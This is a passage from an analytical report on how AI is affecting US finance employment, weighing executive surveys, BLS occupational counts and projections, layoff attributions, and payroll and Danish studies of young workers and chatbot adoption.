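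In Bain's survey, 31% of finance chiefs rated their results as strongly positive. The figure was 41% among those who had scaled up some kind of AI and 25% among those still running pilots. Bain, which sells advice on scaling up AI, presents this gap as a reason to do so. But the survey had only 102 respondents, so the gap could be due to chance, and companies are more likely to scale up projects that are already going well.

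Consero's *AI Deployment in Finance Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2026) reports higher figures. Among 102 finance leaders at investor-backed companies, 42% said they used AI broadly in finance or had fully embedded it, up from 22% a year earlier, and 87% were hiring more staff. Consero sells outsourced finance work to companies like these. Many of them are growing quickly, so they might be hiring with or without AI.

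The survey of 734 finance executives by Baslandze and colleagues is more independent because it builds on a regular survey that Duke University runs with the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta, none of which sells finance software. It covers whole companies rather than finance departments. About 59% of the companies had invested in AI in the previous 12 months, and 85% expected to in the next 12. But median planned spending for 2026 was only $258 per employee at companies with at least 500 workers and $357 at smaller ones, which is two days' pay or less for a typical billing clerk.

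The executives also rated how helpful AI was for particular tasks, using 0 for not helpful, 1 for moderately helpful and 2 for very helpful. The table shows the average ratings from Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), *Internet Appendix to "Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce"*.

| Task | Average rating |
| --- | --- |
| Financial planning and decision-making | 0.88 |
| Budgeting and forecasting | 0.83 |
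| Internal reporting | 0.83 |
| External reporting | 0.69 |
| Cash management | 0.62 |
| Payment methods | 0.58 |
| Treasury | 0.48 |
| Tax strategy | 0.45 |

On average, the executives rated AI below "moderately helpful" for all of these tasks. AI seemed more helpful for planning than for payments, which is surprising because they mostly named clerks when asked whom it would replace. Bain's respondents, in contrast, reported the best results in transactional work such as invoice-to-cash.

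Finance chiefs may notice AI's help mainly with planning because they do some of it themselves and rarely post a payment. They also might not describe software that matches payments by itself as "helpful", since the word suggests a tool that assists somebody, even though such software is more likely to eliminate a clerk's job. The list of tasks also left out billing, cash application and collections, where AI might have scored higher.

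### Which companies have cut finance staff?

Listed US companies report roughly how many people they employ, but generally not how many work in finance, so we can learn little about finance staff from the largest cuts in the news. TechRadar's August 2026 opinion article *The AI layoff narrative is missing the real story* reports that Coinbase has let go of 14% of its staff, PayPal is cutting about one job in five, and Block is down to fewer than 6,000 people.

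These totals cover entire companies. A company with 10,000 employees, 200 of them in finance, could cut 20% of its workforce and lose all of its finance staff or none. PayPal, Block and Coinbase sell financial services, so many of the "finance jobs" they cut may have belonged to software engineers or customer support staff.

Accounts of how companies use AI in their finance departments tend to describe new duties rather than layoffs. Accenture's receivables staff, for example, shifted toward handling disputes after the firm automated more of its payment matching. But software sellers publish many of these accounts and have reason to leave out layoffs. Some savings also wouldn't appear in a company's own headcount. When the finance chief of CREW Network used ChatGPT to combine about 50 ledgers, part of the work it replaced would have gone to outside consultants.

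### What do finance chiefs expect?

Surveys of finance chiefs seem to disagree about how many jobs AI will cost, but they asked about different groups of workers and different periods:

| Survey | Respondents | What they were asked about | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bain, January–February 2026 | 102 senior finance executives | AI's effect on transactional finance jobs over 12 months | About half expected cuts |
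| JPMorgan, November 2025 | 1,500 finance executives at midsize US companies | AI's effect on total headcount in 2026 | 60% expected none |
| Duke and Federal Reserve, November–December 2025 | 548 US finance executives | Total headcount in 2026, for any reason | 15% planned cuts, 26% no change |
| Baslandze and colleagues, November 2025–January 2026 | 734 finance executives | Which roles AI had replaced or would replace | 44% named some, 50% said none |
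| Survey reported by WICPA, May 2026 | Finance chiefs | Finance headcount over three years | 30% expected cuts |

All three results come from CFO Brew, the third from *CFOs are deprioritizing headcount growth, survey says* (2026). They are compatible because the chair maker could cut 5 of its 20 receivables clerks without noticeably changing its total headcount, especially if it hired five salespeople the same year.

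The last row comes from *CFOs expect smaller finance teams amid AI push, survey finds* (2026) by WICPA, Wisconsin's association of accountants. Only 30% of the finance chiefs surveyed expected a smaller finance team, but 64% expected their teams to shift away from junior roles. Many of them must therefore expect to have fewer junior staff without shrinking the team. A company can do that by replacing a departing clerk with an analyst, which keeps headcount the same but leaves one fewer clerk's job.

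Companies have planned to spend more on technology and slow their hiring. Gartner (2026) surveyed more than 300 finance leaders in October 2025 and found that 75% planned to raise technology budgets, including 48% who planned increases of at least 10%. Gartner also found that 21% of finance chiefs planned to increase staff by 4% to 9% in 2026, down from 31% a year earlier. Nauman Abbasi, a Gartner analyst, attributes the change to automation and AI. But companies worried about sales would also hire less, so these plans don't show how much of the slowdown is due to AI.

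Companies' AI investments in finance lean toward productivity more often than toward better decisions. The shares were 45% and 20% in Gartner's *Survey Shows 45% of CFOs Say Their AI Investments Lean Toward Productivity* (2026), which covered 204 finance leaders in March. Gartner thinks this is the wrong balance. This matters for staff because a finance chief who buys software to save time will eventually have to decide what to do with that time.

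### How do the expected cuts compare with actual ones?

Baslandze and colleagues asked executives how their company's use of AI had affected total employment over the last 12 months and how they expected it to affect employment over the next 12. The table shows the average answers.

| Companies | Effect of AI on employment in 2025 | Effect expected in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 or more employees | –0.01% | –0.70% |
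| Fewer than 500 employees | –0.01% | +0.08% |
| Said AI would replace some roles | –0.14% | –0.55% |
| Said AI would replace no roles | +0.08% | +0.22% |

At a large company with 10,000 employees, the averages would mean that AI removed one job in 2025 and would remove 70 in 2026. Baslandze and colleagues estimate that the expected cuts would total about 500,000 US jobs, or less than 0.4% of all US jobs. According to AI News (2026), over 90% of nearly 6,000 executives surveyed in four countries reported no measurable effect of AI on headcount in three years, which is consistent with the low figure for 2025.

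The pattern is clearest for clerical work. Companies that described AI as replacing office and administrative work, rather than enhancing it, reported almost no additional job losses from AI in 2025 (0.04 percentage points) but expected an additional 0.88 points in 2026. Companies that considered lower labor costs an important reason to invest in AI showed a similar increase, from 0.13 points to 1.01.

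On average, the executives also estimated that 19% of their staff did routine clerical work, and they expected that share to fall by 0.8 percentage points within a year and 2.2 points within three. If total headcount stayed the same, about one in nine clerical jobs would disappear in three years. The survey question included "data entry, accounting" as examples of routine work, so some of those jobs may belong to accountants.

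The gap between 2025 and 2026 may mean that finance chiefs saw what newer AI could do and correctly expected a turning point. Or they may expect cuts every year that don't happen, as with many earlier forecasts of automation. In the Duke and Federal Reserve survey, average forecasts of revenue, prices, wages and costs for 2022–2025 were close to what happened. But executives have decades of experience with wages and almost none with AI agents, so their forecasts of AI's effects may be less accurate.

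The question about total employment would also miss most cuts in a finance department, because respondents chose from ranges and any change smaller than 1% counted as "little to no change". If a company with 10,000 employees eliminated 80 of its 200 finance jobs, the department would shrink by 40% but the company by only 0.8%, so its finance chief would correctly report little to no change. The near-zero average for 2025 is good evidence against mass layoffs, but it can't rule out large cuts to small teams.

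Bain's survey focuses more closely on finance departments, and it also found less saving than companies had hoped for. According to CFO Brew, 43% of respondents named cost and efficiency as a top objective. When Bain asked about the biggest gain so far, 48% named speed and 34% named headcount or cost savings. Some of the companies in that 34% must have spent less on staff or suppliers, but Bain's category doesn't separate the two.

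### Did AI cause the layoffs that companies blame on it?

Employers had blamed AI for 112,713 job cuts by mid-October 2026, but labor data don't support that explanation, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). The count is based on the reasons employers give, which they don't have to prove.

A made-up example shows how such a reason can mislead. The earlier receivables team had 20 clerks for 18,000 invoices a month at 10 minutes each. Suppose sales fall by a quarter, to 13,500 invoices, and AI cuts the time per invoice to 8 minutes. The company now needs 12 clerks and lays off eight. The fall in sales alone would have eliminated five jobs, and AI accounts for the other three. The company could truthfully announce that it has automated its receivables and needs eight fewer people, and investors would probably prefer that explanation to news of falling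 sales.

CFO Brew interviewed several experts for *'AI-related' layoffs may not be all they appear* (2026) who doubt that AI is taking many finance jobs yet. Peter Cappelli, a management professor, thinks some announcements of AI-related layoffs are spin, because investors like to hear that a company is benefiting from AI. Zhao, another expert, thinks many layoffs are meant to free up money for other uses rather than to replace workers with AI. For example, a company might cut one product team to pay for AI in another. Those layoffs wouldn't have happened without AI, but AI didn't take over the work of the people who left.

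Cappelli also argues that language models can replace single tasks but not entire roles, and that redesigning work around them is slow and often expensive. The companies that run AI forecasts alongside their old ones support the second point well. But replacing single tasks can still reduce the number of jobs. In the example above, AI saved two minutes per invoice without replacing any clerk's entire role, and that was enough to eliminate three jobs because the other clerks could share the remaining work.

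If AI had taken over much of the work at companies that announce layoffs, those companies should be producing more per worker. Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) reports that research by Mark Ma found no measurable link between managers' optimism about AI and productivity. This is a reason to distrust optimistic announcements, but it is weaker evidence about clerks, because a finance department is such a small part of most companies that even a large improvement there would barely change output per worker.

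Hiring figures are also inconclusive. Ryan Nunn, research director at the Yale Budget Lab, told CFO Brew that hiring in finance and insurance has slowed a little as companies in the sector adopted AI. But hiring has slowed in the rest of the economy too. His figures also cover banks and insurers, not the finance departments of other companies.

An employer's claim is more believable if it names the work that AI now does. Human Resources Director reports that Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which counts announced layoffs, and Lightcast, which analyzes job postings, both recommend that employers name this work in their plans. For the receivables team, the employer would publish the number of invoices and the staff hours per invoice before and after the cuts. With those figures, anyone could separate the three jobs lost to AI from the five lost to falling sales.

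Counts of layoffs can also miss jobs that AI did eliminate. If two clerks leave a team of 20 each year and the company doesn't replace them, the team shrinks to 14 in three years without any layoffs, and the loss shows up only in the number of people employed. Finance leaders at the 2025 Gartner conference described roughly this pattern.

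## How has employment in finance jobs changed?

The number of US billing clerks has fallen by a little under 1% a year since 2005, while the numbers of accountants and financial managers have grown. The number of billing clerks seems to have fallen slightly faster after 2022, but the difference is within the survey's margin of error. Hospitals and medical practices account for nearly all of the latest fall. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the numbers of bookkeeping clerks and bill collectors to fall slowly until 2035, though it assumes technology will advance about as fast as it has in the past.

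### Fewer clerks, more accountants and managers

The most detailed US counts come from a survey in which employers report how many people they have in each occupation. For billing clerks, the table uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2005*, its *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011* and two later editions. The counts of accountants and managers come from *May 2015 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* and *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), which covers May 2025. The row for bookkeeping clerks repeats Autor and Thompson's census figures, which aren't comparable in size with the survey counts.

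| Occupation | Period | First count | Last count | Average change per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1980–2018 | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | –1.0% |
| Billing and posting clerks | 2005–2011 | 513,020 | 485,820 | –0.9% |
| Billing and posting clerks | 2011–2022 | 485,820 | 441,980 | –0.9% |
| Billing and posting clerks | 2022–2023 | 441,980 | 430,220 | –2.7% |
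| Accountants and auditors | 2015–2025 | 1,226,910 | 1,449,500 | +1.7% |
| Financial managers | 2015–2025 | 531,120 | 841,710 | +4.7% |
| All occupations | 2015–2025 | 137.9 million | 155.5 million | +1.2% |

The number of accountants grew faster than employment as a whole, rising from 8.9 to 9.3 of every 1,000 US jobs. Accounting software didn't reduce the number of accountants in that decade.

The number of financial managers grew by 58% in ten years, about as fast as management jobs of all kinds, which grew by 60%. Some of the growth may come from employers giving more people the title of manager. The number of accountants per financial manager fell from 2.3 in 2015 to 1.7 in 2025.

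The Bureau of Labor Statistics' May 2021 estimates were the first to rely entirely on new occupational definitions, and they also used a new estimation method. Any comparison across 2021 mixes real changes in employment with changes in how the Bureau counts. Financial analysts are the clearest case. The Bureau counted 268,360 of them in May 2015, but the new definitions put financial risk specialists in a separate category, so the number of analysts would have dropped even if nobody had lost a job.

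### How quickly would the survey notice job losses?

The survey's estimates are slow to reflect sudden changes because each year's figures combine six rounds of data collection, or panels, spread over three years. The panels for the May 2025 estimates run from November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released, to May 2025. The Bureau adjusts the total number of jobs at each employer to match recent records, but the mix of occupations comes from all six panels.

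If every company cut its billing clerks by 10% in October 2024, only the last two of the six panels in the May 2025 estimate would show the cut. If all six panels counted equally, that estimate would show a fall of 3.3%. The full 10% would first appear in the May 2027 estimates, which the Bureau would probably publish in spring 2028.

For the same reason, a one-year change in these figures is closer to the average yearly change over three years. The Daily Herald, a suburban Chicago newspaper, reports that in the survey the number of customer service representatives fell by 130,180, or 4.8%, in the year to May 2025, and that most kinds of secretary fell by 1.8%. For the combined figures to drop 4.8%, the two newest panels would need to show roughly 14% fewer customer service representatives than the two they replaced. That is a far steeper decline than billing clerks had before 2022.

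The government's household survey shows changes sooner, but its sample is too small to track a single finance occupation well. According to FRED's *Employed full time*, a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, the number of full-time billing clerks rose from 316,000 in 2000 to 356,000 in 2001. The actual number almost certainly didn't grow 13% in one year. A change of that size in the survey today would be equally weak evidence of an effect from AI.

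### Did the decline speed up after ChatGPT?

The number of billing clerks fell by an average of 3,985 a year between May 2011 and May 2022. If that trend had continued, there would have been about 438,000 in May 2023 and 434,000 in May 2024. Comparing these projections with the actual counts is one way to see whether the pace changed.

| | Old trend | Actual count | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
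| May 2023 | 438,000 | 430,220 | –7,800 (–1.8%) |
| 2024 | 434,000 | 429,800 | –4,200 (–1.0%) |

The 2024 count comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections, which also include self-employed people, so the gap for employees alone may be slightly larger.

Neither gap is large compared with sampling error, the error that comes from surveying only some employers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives the May 2022 count a relative standard error of 1.2%, or about 5,300 clerks, so the true number was probably within 10,600 of the estimate. If the 2023 count was equally precise and the two surveys were independent, the 2023 gap has a standard error of about 7,800, the same size as the gap. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. The surveys aren't independent, because they share four of their six panels. This overlap cancels some of their errors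 but also makes any real change look smaller.

The timing also makes AI an unlikely explanation for the 2023 gap. Only one of the six panels used for that count dates from after ChatGPT's release, and few employers could have reorganized their billing around a chatbot by May 2023. The gap then narrowed in 2024 instead of widening.

The number of billing clerks fell by 11,760 between May 2022 and May 2023. Of that fall, 11,310 was in doctors' offices, general hospitals and the offices of other health practitioners, where the number went from 137,080 to 125,770. In all other industries combined, it barely changed, from 304,900 to 304,450. Estimates for single industries are less precise than the national total, but they give no sign that employers outside health care were cutting billing staff unusually fast.

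Even a large gap would show that the pace had changed, but not why. For example, hospitals could have merged their billing offices or hired outside firms.

A modest effect of AI would also take a long time to show up in the employment data. The estimated number of billing clerks has a standard error of 1.2%, so it has to change by about 3.3% between two independent surveys before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. At the earlier pace of change, that would take nearly four years. The May 2015 standard errors imply a similar threshold for budget analysts (3.0%) and a lower one for accountants and financial managers (1.7%). The ten-year averages for accountants and financial managers can't show whether their growth slowed after 2022.

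### Pay

Clerks' pay shows little sign of weakening so far. It might weaken if employers needed far fewer clerks, because more people would be competing for each job. Between May 2024 and May 2025, median pay rose by 3.0% for bookkeeping clerks, the same as for all US workers. It rose by 2.2% for bill collectors and by 2.8%, to $48,500, for billing clerks, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Wages 43-3021.00*.

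Payroll clerks had the largest pay increase, at 5.4%, although the Bureau expects their number to fall faster than that of any other group of finance clerks discussed here. This would fit Autor and Thompson's account of what happened to accounting clerks, but pay could also have risen only because the lowest-paid payroll clerks left.

The longer record is worse for people with degrees. The table compares median pay in May 2015 and May 2025, without adjusting for inflation:

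| Occupation | 2015 | 2025 | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accountants and auditors | $67,200 | $83,680 | 25% |
| Budget analysts | $71,600 | $91,640 | 28% |
| Financial analysts | $80,300 | $103,570 | 29% |
| Financial managers | $118,000 | $166,570 | 41% |
| All workers | $36,200 | $50,980 | 41% |

Accountants became more numerous, but over the decade their pay grew about 1.2 percentage points a year more slowly than the median worker's. In the latest year the difference in growth was only about half a point, based on the 2024 figure in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Accountants and Auditors*. So accountants' pay has fallen relative to the median for reasons that mostly predate current AI, and it doesn't seem to be falling faster now. The figures for financial analysts are less reliable because of the change in definition.

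### What does the Bureau expect by 2035?

The Bureau of Labor Statistics updates its ten-year employment projections every year, most recently in August 2026 for 2025 to 2035. Its *Occupations with the largest job declines* lists three kinds of finance clerk among the 30 occupations that the Bureau expects to lose the most jobs. This report's table also includes billing clerks and accountants, using figures from the previous edition. The accountants' figures come from O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends 13-2011.00*.

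| Occupation | Period | Jobs at start | Jobs at end | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | 2025–2035 | 159,600 | 134,300 | –15.9% |
| Bill and account collectors | 2025–2035 | 160,200 | 143,400 | –10.4% |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 2025–2035 | 1,532,400 | 1,446,800 | –5.6% |
| Billing and posting clerks | 2024–2034 | 429,800 | 427,900 | –0.4% |
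| Accountants and auditors | 2024–2034 | 1,579,800 | 1,652,600 | +4.6% |
| All occupations | 2025–2035 | 170.3 million | 176.2 million | +3.5% |

These counts include self-employed people, so they don't match the employer survey. The survey's figure of 1,449,500 accountants for May 2025 is 8% lower than the 1,579,800 here, but accountants did not lose 8% of their jobs in a year.

The Bureau projects surprisingly small declines. The number of bookkeeping clerks would fall by about 0.6% a year, compared with about 1% a year between 1980 and 2018. The number of billing clerks would fall by 1,900 over ten years, though it used to fall by about twice that many every year. If the old trend continued, there would be about 390,000 billing clerks in 2034. The newer edition doesn't list billing clerks among the 30 largest declines, so the Bureau must expect them to lose fewer than about 13,200 jobs,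 or 3%.

The Bureau gives a different reason for each occupation:

- **Bookkeeping clerks.** Software has automated many of their tasks, so fewer people can do the same work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects those who remain to do more analysis and advising.
- **Bill collectors.** Better software and automated calling let each collector handle more accounts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects student, credit card and mortgage debt to keep up some demand for them.
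- **Billing clerks.** Growth in health care creates billing work, while automated invoice processing reduces the number of people needed to do it.
- **Payroll clerks.** Automation of payroll and timekeeping reduces the need for them.

The reason given for billing clerks is the least convincing, because almost all of the billing clerk jobs lost between 2022 and 2023 were in health care. More patients mean more bills, but a clinic doesn't need more clerks if its software handles the extra bills.

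In its 2024–2034 list of factors affecting employment, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects demand for financial managers to grow as companies focus more on risk and hold more cash. It lists no special factor for accountants or budget analysts. It cites AI as a reason for declines among insurance claims adjusters and secretaries, but for billing and bookkeeping clerks it cites only "automated billing software" and "automated bookkeeping software".

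### How do the projections allow for AI?

The Bureau of Labor Statistics allows for AI cautiously in its employment projections. It starts by assuming that technology and productivity will advance in line with past experience, according to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*. Its staff then study new technologies, including language models and AI agents, and adjust the projections where they find convincing evidence of a change. The Bureau defends this approach partly by arguing that employers take time to work out how to use new technology, but it acknowledges that AI may progress faster than in the past.

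Evidence from companies so far supports the point about delay, since most finance departments still had AI projects in pilots or limited production in early 2026. But ten years is long enough for companies to expand these projects. If AI agents become reliable enough to handle most exceptions in the next few years, projections based on past trends will overestimate the number of clerks' jobs.

The answers of finance executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues imply a much faster change, with about one in nine routine clerical jobs disappearing within three years. In *Employment Projections* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects office and administrative support jobs to fall by 4.0%, or 752,100 jobs, over ten years. It attributes this partly to automation tools, "including those powered by AI". The two forecasts are unlikely to both be right, even though they cover somewhat different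 groups of jobs.

With its latest projections, the Bureau also began sorting occupations into four categories of AI exposure, from low to very high. According to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, it ranks each occupation on five existing measures. Three, including the scores by Eloundou and colleagues, estimate what AI could do, and the other two use records of what people do with Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. The Bureau warns that a high category is not a forecast of job losses.

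The categories have the same weaknesses as the measures they are based on, including outdated estimates of what AI can do. They are also relative, so if AI became twice as capable at every job, no occupation would change category.

### Why does a shrinking occupation have so many openings?

The Bureau expects the number of bookkeeping clerks to fall by 85,600 over the decade to 2035, but it still expects about 144,100 openings for them each year. It projected fewer openings, 124,200 a year, for accountants, a growing occupation of similar size.

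The explanation is turnover. Bookkeeping clerks retire, leave work for other reasons or move to other occupations, and employers replace most of them. The arithmetic for an average year looks like this:

| | Bookkeeping clerks per year |
| --- | --- |
| Leave the occupation | 152,700 |
| Employers hire as replacements | 144,100 |
| Jobs lost | 8,600 |

About one clerk in ten leaves each year, and employers replace all but about one in 18 of those who leave. Bill collectors have fewer openings, about 11,200 a year, and employers would not replace about one in eight of those who leave. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 1.7 million openings a year in office and administrative support as a whole, despite the overall decline in employment.

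So a person looking for a bookkeeping job can still find one. But the same turnover would let employment fall much faster than the Bureau expects. If employers replaced only half of the bookkeeping clerks who left, the occupation would shrink by about 5% a year. After ten years it would be 40% smaller, possibly without any layoffs.

### What do job openings add?

Job openings can fall before employment does. Goldman Sachs economists found that openings in occupations where AI is likely to replace workers had fallen below pre-pandemic levels, according to the Daily Herald. Openings fell more gradually in occupations that AI is more likely to assist or that have little exposure to it. These groups are not specific to finance, and the result depends on how the economists classified each occupation.

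Changes in turnover also make job openings hard to interpret. When the job market is weak, people tend to stay in their jobs, so employers have fewer vacancies to advertise. If the share of bookkeeping clerks who leave each year fell from 10% to 8%, openings would drop by about 30,000 a year, or roughly a fifth, even if employers wanted as many clerks as before. A fall in openings is better evidence of lower demand for clerks if turnover hasn't also fallen.

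### Work that moves to other companies and countries

The employer survey covers workplaces in the US and some of its territories. If a US company lays off 12 of its 20 receivables clerks and outsources their work to a firm in Manila, the US count falls by 12, although software hasn't replaced anybody. If the Manila firm later uses AI to cut its own 12 clerks to four, the US count doesn't change. Someone relying on US figures could therefore overestimate automation in the first case and miss it in the second.

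The second case may become more common. Companies usually send routine, well-documented work to places like India and the Philippines because a distant team needs clear instructions. Such work is also easier to automate, so American surveys may never have counted some of the first clerks to lose their jobs to American companies' AI. But these clerks earn less than American ones, so a company saves less money by automating each job.

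Outsourcing within the US is easier to track, because the job moves to another industry but stays in the same occupation. In May 2022, 30,150 billing clerks worked for firms that provide accounting, bookkeeping and payroll services. The Bureau uses a separate label, "sourcing change", for occupations where it expects work to move to other firms. It applies that label to pay and benefits managers, but attributes the projected declines in billing and bookkeeping clerks to higher productivity. That explanation covers only the next ten years, so it doesn't rule out offshoring as a cause of the losses since 2005.

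## How much of the change was caused by AI?

Nobody seems to have shown that AI caused a measurable part of the decline in finance clerk jobs. Most of that decline continues a trend that began decades before ChatGPT. The best evidence of an AI effect concerns US workers aged 22 to 25. By June 2026, their employment in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with other jobs. Those occupations include accountant, bookkeeper and billing clerk, but also software developer and receptionist. The estimated effect roughly halves when researchers allow for education. A Danish study that surveyed accountants and office clerks found no effect by the end of 2024.

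### What else could have reduced finance jobs?

At least five other causes could have changed employment in finance over the same years. Each should produce a different pattern in the data:

| Cause | Jobs that would shrink | Timing | Other signs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older accounting software and RPA | Clerks who process transactions | A steady decline from long before 2022 | Employers don't replace people who leave |
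| Offshoring | Any work that a distant team can do | A sudden drop when a company moves a team | Experienced staff lose jobs too, and jobs appear abroad |
| Interest rates and hiring cycles | Most occupations, especially in industries like construction | From 2022, easing once rates fall | People looking for a first job suffer most |
| Debt-collection rules and volumes | Collectors only | After a new rule, or when fewer people pay late | The number of collectors follows the amount of overdue debt |
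| Shortage of accountants | Accountants, but not clerks | Gradual | Pay rises and openings stay unfilled |
| AI | Jobs whose tasks AI can do | After 2022, and faster as AI improves | Companies that use AI cut more than similar companies that don't |

The number of billing clerks was already falling before 2022, presumably mostly because of software and outsourcing. If that trend continued, it would account for about two-thirds of the jobs lost between 2022 and 2024. The remaining loss is within the survey's margin of error, and other changes after 2022 could explain it just as well as AI could.

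In debt collection, the effect of AI on employment is hard to separate from the effects of regulation and overdue debt. Regulation F, which limits how often US agencies can call about a debt, took effect a year before ChatGPT appeared. Anyone comparing the number of collectors in 2021 and 2024 could easily mistake the effect of that rule for an effect of AI. A rise in overdue debt could hide an effect of AI, because agencies would need more collectors.

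A shortage of accountants doesn't fit the ten-year figures well. Employers had 18% more accountants in 2025 than in 2015, and accountants' pay grew more slowly than the median worker's, though a severe shortage should have made it grow faster. But if fewer students chose accounting, the number of young accountants could still fall even if AI had no effect.

Offshoring is probably the hardest cause to separate from AI, because it affects the same routine work and US data don't track jobs that move abroad.

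### The gap for young American workers

The most detailed US evidence comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, who used records from the payroll company ADP. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at companies that used ADP continuously from January 2021 through June 2026. (ADP helps fund the researchers' lab, but it has no obvious stake in the result.) They sorted occupations into fifths by the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues, and measured how employment had changed since November 2022:

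| Workers | Change in employment |
| --- | --- |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | –11% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| Ages 35–49, two most exposed fifths | About +10% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth | About +4% |
| All workers in the sample | About +6% |

The 19% figure comes from the first two rows. If young people's employment in the exposed jobs had also grown by 10%, it would be at 110% of its 2022 level. It is at 89%, which is 19% lower. About half of the gap is a fall in employment, and the other half is growth that didn't happen.

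The gap comes from hiring, not layoffs. Young workers have become less likely to leave their employers since 2022, and the decline has been at least as large in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. This pattern would be expected if finance departments kept their clerks but didn't replace those who left. A shortage of young applicants could also reduce hiring, but employers would then probably have to raise starting pay, and starting pay for young people shows no clear relationship with AI exposure.

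About 30% of the payroll records lack a job title, so the researchers filled in many of the missing titles from the same worker's other records. In the most exposed fifth, young people's employment fell by 12% with these titles filled in and by 8% without them.

### Do other causes explain the gap?

Critics soon offered other explanations. Google economists blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). The timing fits, since the Federal Reserve started raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release.

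Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by comparing occupations that are about equally sensitive to interest rates, and did the same for remote work and education. The table covers companies with records back to 2018 and shows how far young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell behind their employment in the least exposed fifth.

| Comparison allows for | Gap, in percentage points |
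| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, partly because the jobs most sensitive to them, such as those in construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. The gap also kept widening after rates stabilized and then fell. But the measure of sensitivity dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may be a poor guide to office jobs.

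Education could explain about half of the gap. AI-exposed jobs tend to require degrees, so anything else that hurt young graduates, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic, would look like an effect of AI. But AI may be especially good at the kind of knowledge people learn in college, in which case adjusting for education hides part of AI's effect. The researchers can't tell from the data which is right, so they treat 18 and 9 points as the two ends of a range. With all three factors included, the remaining 8 points could be due to chance.

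The role of remote work is more disputed. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job ads and found that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and hiring, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge. In the payroll data, it accounts for little of the link.

The researchers also found a gap among jobs that people can't do from home, which they take as evidence that outsourcing isn't the whole explanation. This doesn't help much with finance jobs, because the classification they used counts bookkeeping clerks among these jobs, even though companies often send bookkeeping abroad.

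Employment in exposed jobs was also changing unusually before ChatGPT. Between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, probably because office staff could keep working through the pandemic while workers such as dishwashers couldn't. That relative gain had disappeared by November 2022. A return to normal explains that fall, but not the further 17-point drop since.

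The gap is largest in the states that use Claude most, where young people's employment in the most exposed fifth fell by about 19%. If AI is reducing employment, it should produce this pattern, but those states may also differ in other ways, such as having more technology companies.

### A smaller gap in government data

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their comparison using the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau household survey. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs fell 13.2 points behind in the ADP data but only 2.2 points behind in the survey, and the 2.2-point gap could be due to chance.

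The two sources disagree mainly about certain industries:

| Industry group | Gap in ADP data | Gap in the survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Professional, information and financial services | –23 points | –21 points |
| Education, health care and public administration | –7 points | +25 points |

In the second group, young people's employment grew faster in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed, according to the survey. This matters for billing clerks because at least 29% of them work in health care, and a result from banks and consulting firms may not apply to a hospital's billing office. Part of the disagreement may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weighted its 2024 responses. ADP's customers also tend to be larger than the average US company, so some of the missing young workers may have found jobs at small firms outside the sample.

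### Danish workplaces with and without chatbots

Exposure scores don't show whether a particular employer uses AI. To find out, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024, in 11 highly exposed occupations including accountants and office clerks. The study linked their answers to official monthly records of jobs, hours and earnings through December 2024.

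About 43% of the workers said their employer encouraged them to use chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard compared how employment changed after ChatGPT's release at these workers' workplaces and at the others, much as Choi and Xie did with companies that adopted accounting software. They found no difference in total employment, and their estimates are precise enough to rule out an effect larger than 2%.

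The share of young workers also fell in several AI-exposed occupations in Denmark, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Across the 11 occupations studied, the share of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 0.6 percentage points. Even the largest chatbot effect within the study's margin of error would explain only 0.14 points of that decline.

Humlum and Vestergaard found no statistically significant effect on employment or earnings for accountants or office clerks, although their estimates for single occupations are much less precise. They also list the occupations in which young people's employment fell. The list includes software developers, lawyers and financial advisors, but not accountants or office clerks.

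Chatbots may have had no effect partly because 85% of users spent the time they saved on other work. Chatbots may also have helped some people move into clerical jobs. Users were more likely than non-users to have changed occupation since 2022, most clearly into IT support and to some extent into office work. They were no more likely to have moved into accounting, probably because it requires years of study.

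This is the best evidence on whether adopting AI changes employment, but it has three weaknesses for finance jobs:

- **It ends in December 2024.** AI agents that can work through a month-end close came later.
- **It asks about chatbots.** A company whose software matches 90% of payments by itself would count as a non-adopter if it didn't encourage staff to use a chatbot.
- **It compares workplaces with each other.** If all employers froze hiring because they expected AI to improve, the comparison would show nothing.

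### What national figures show

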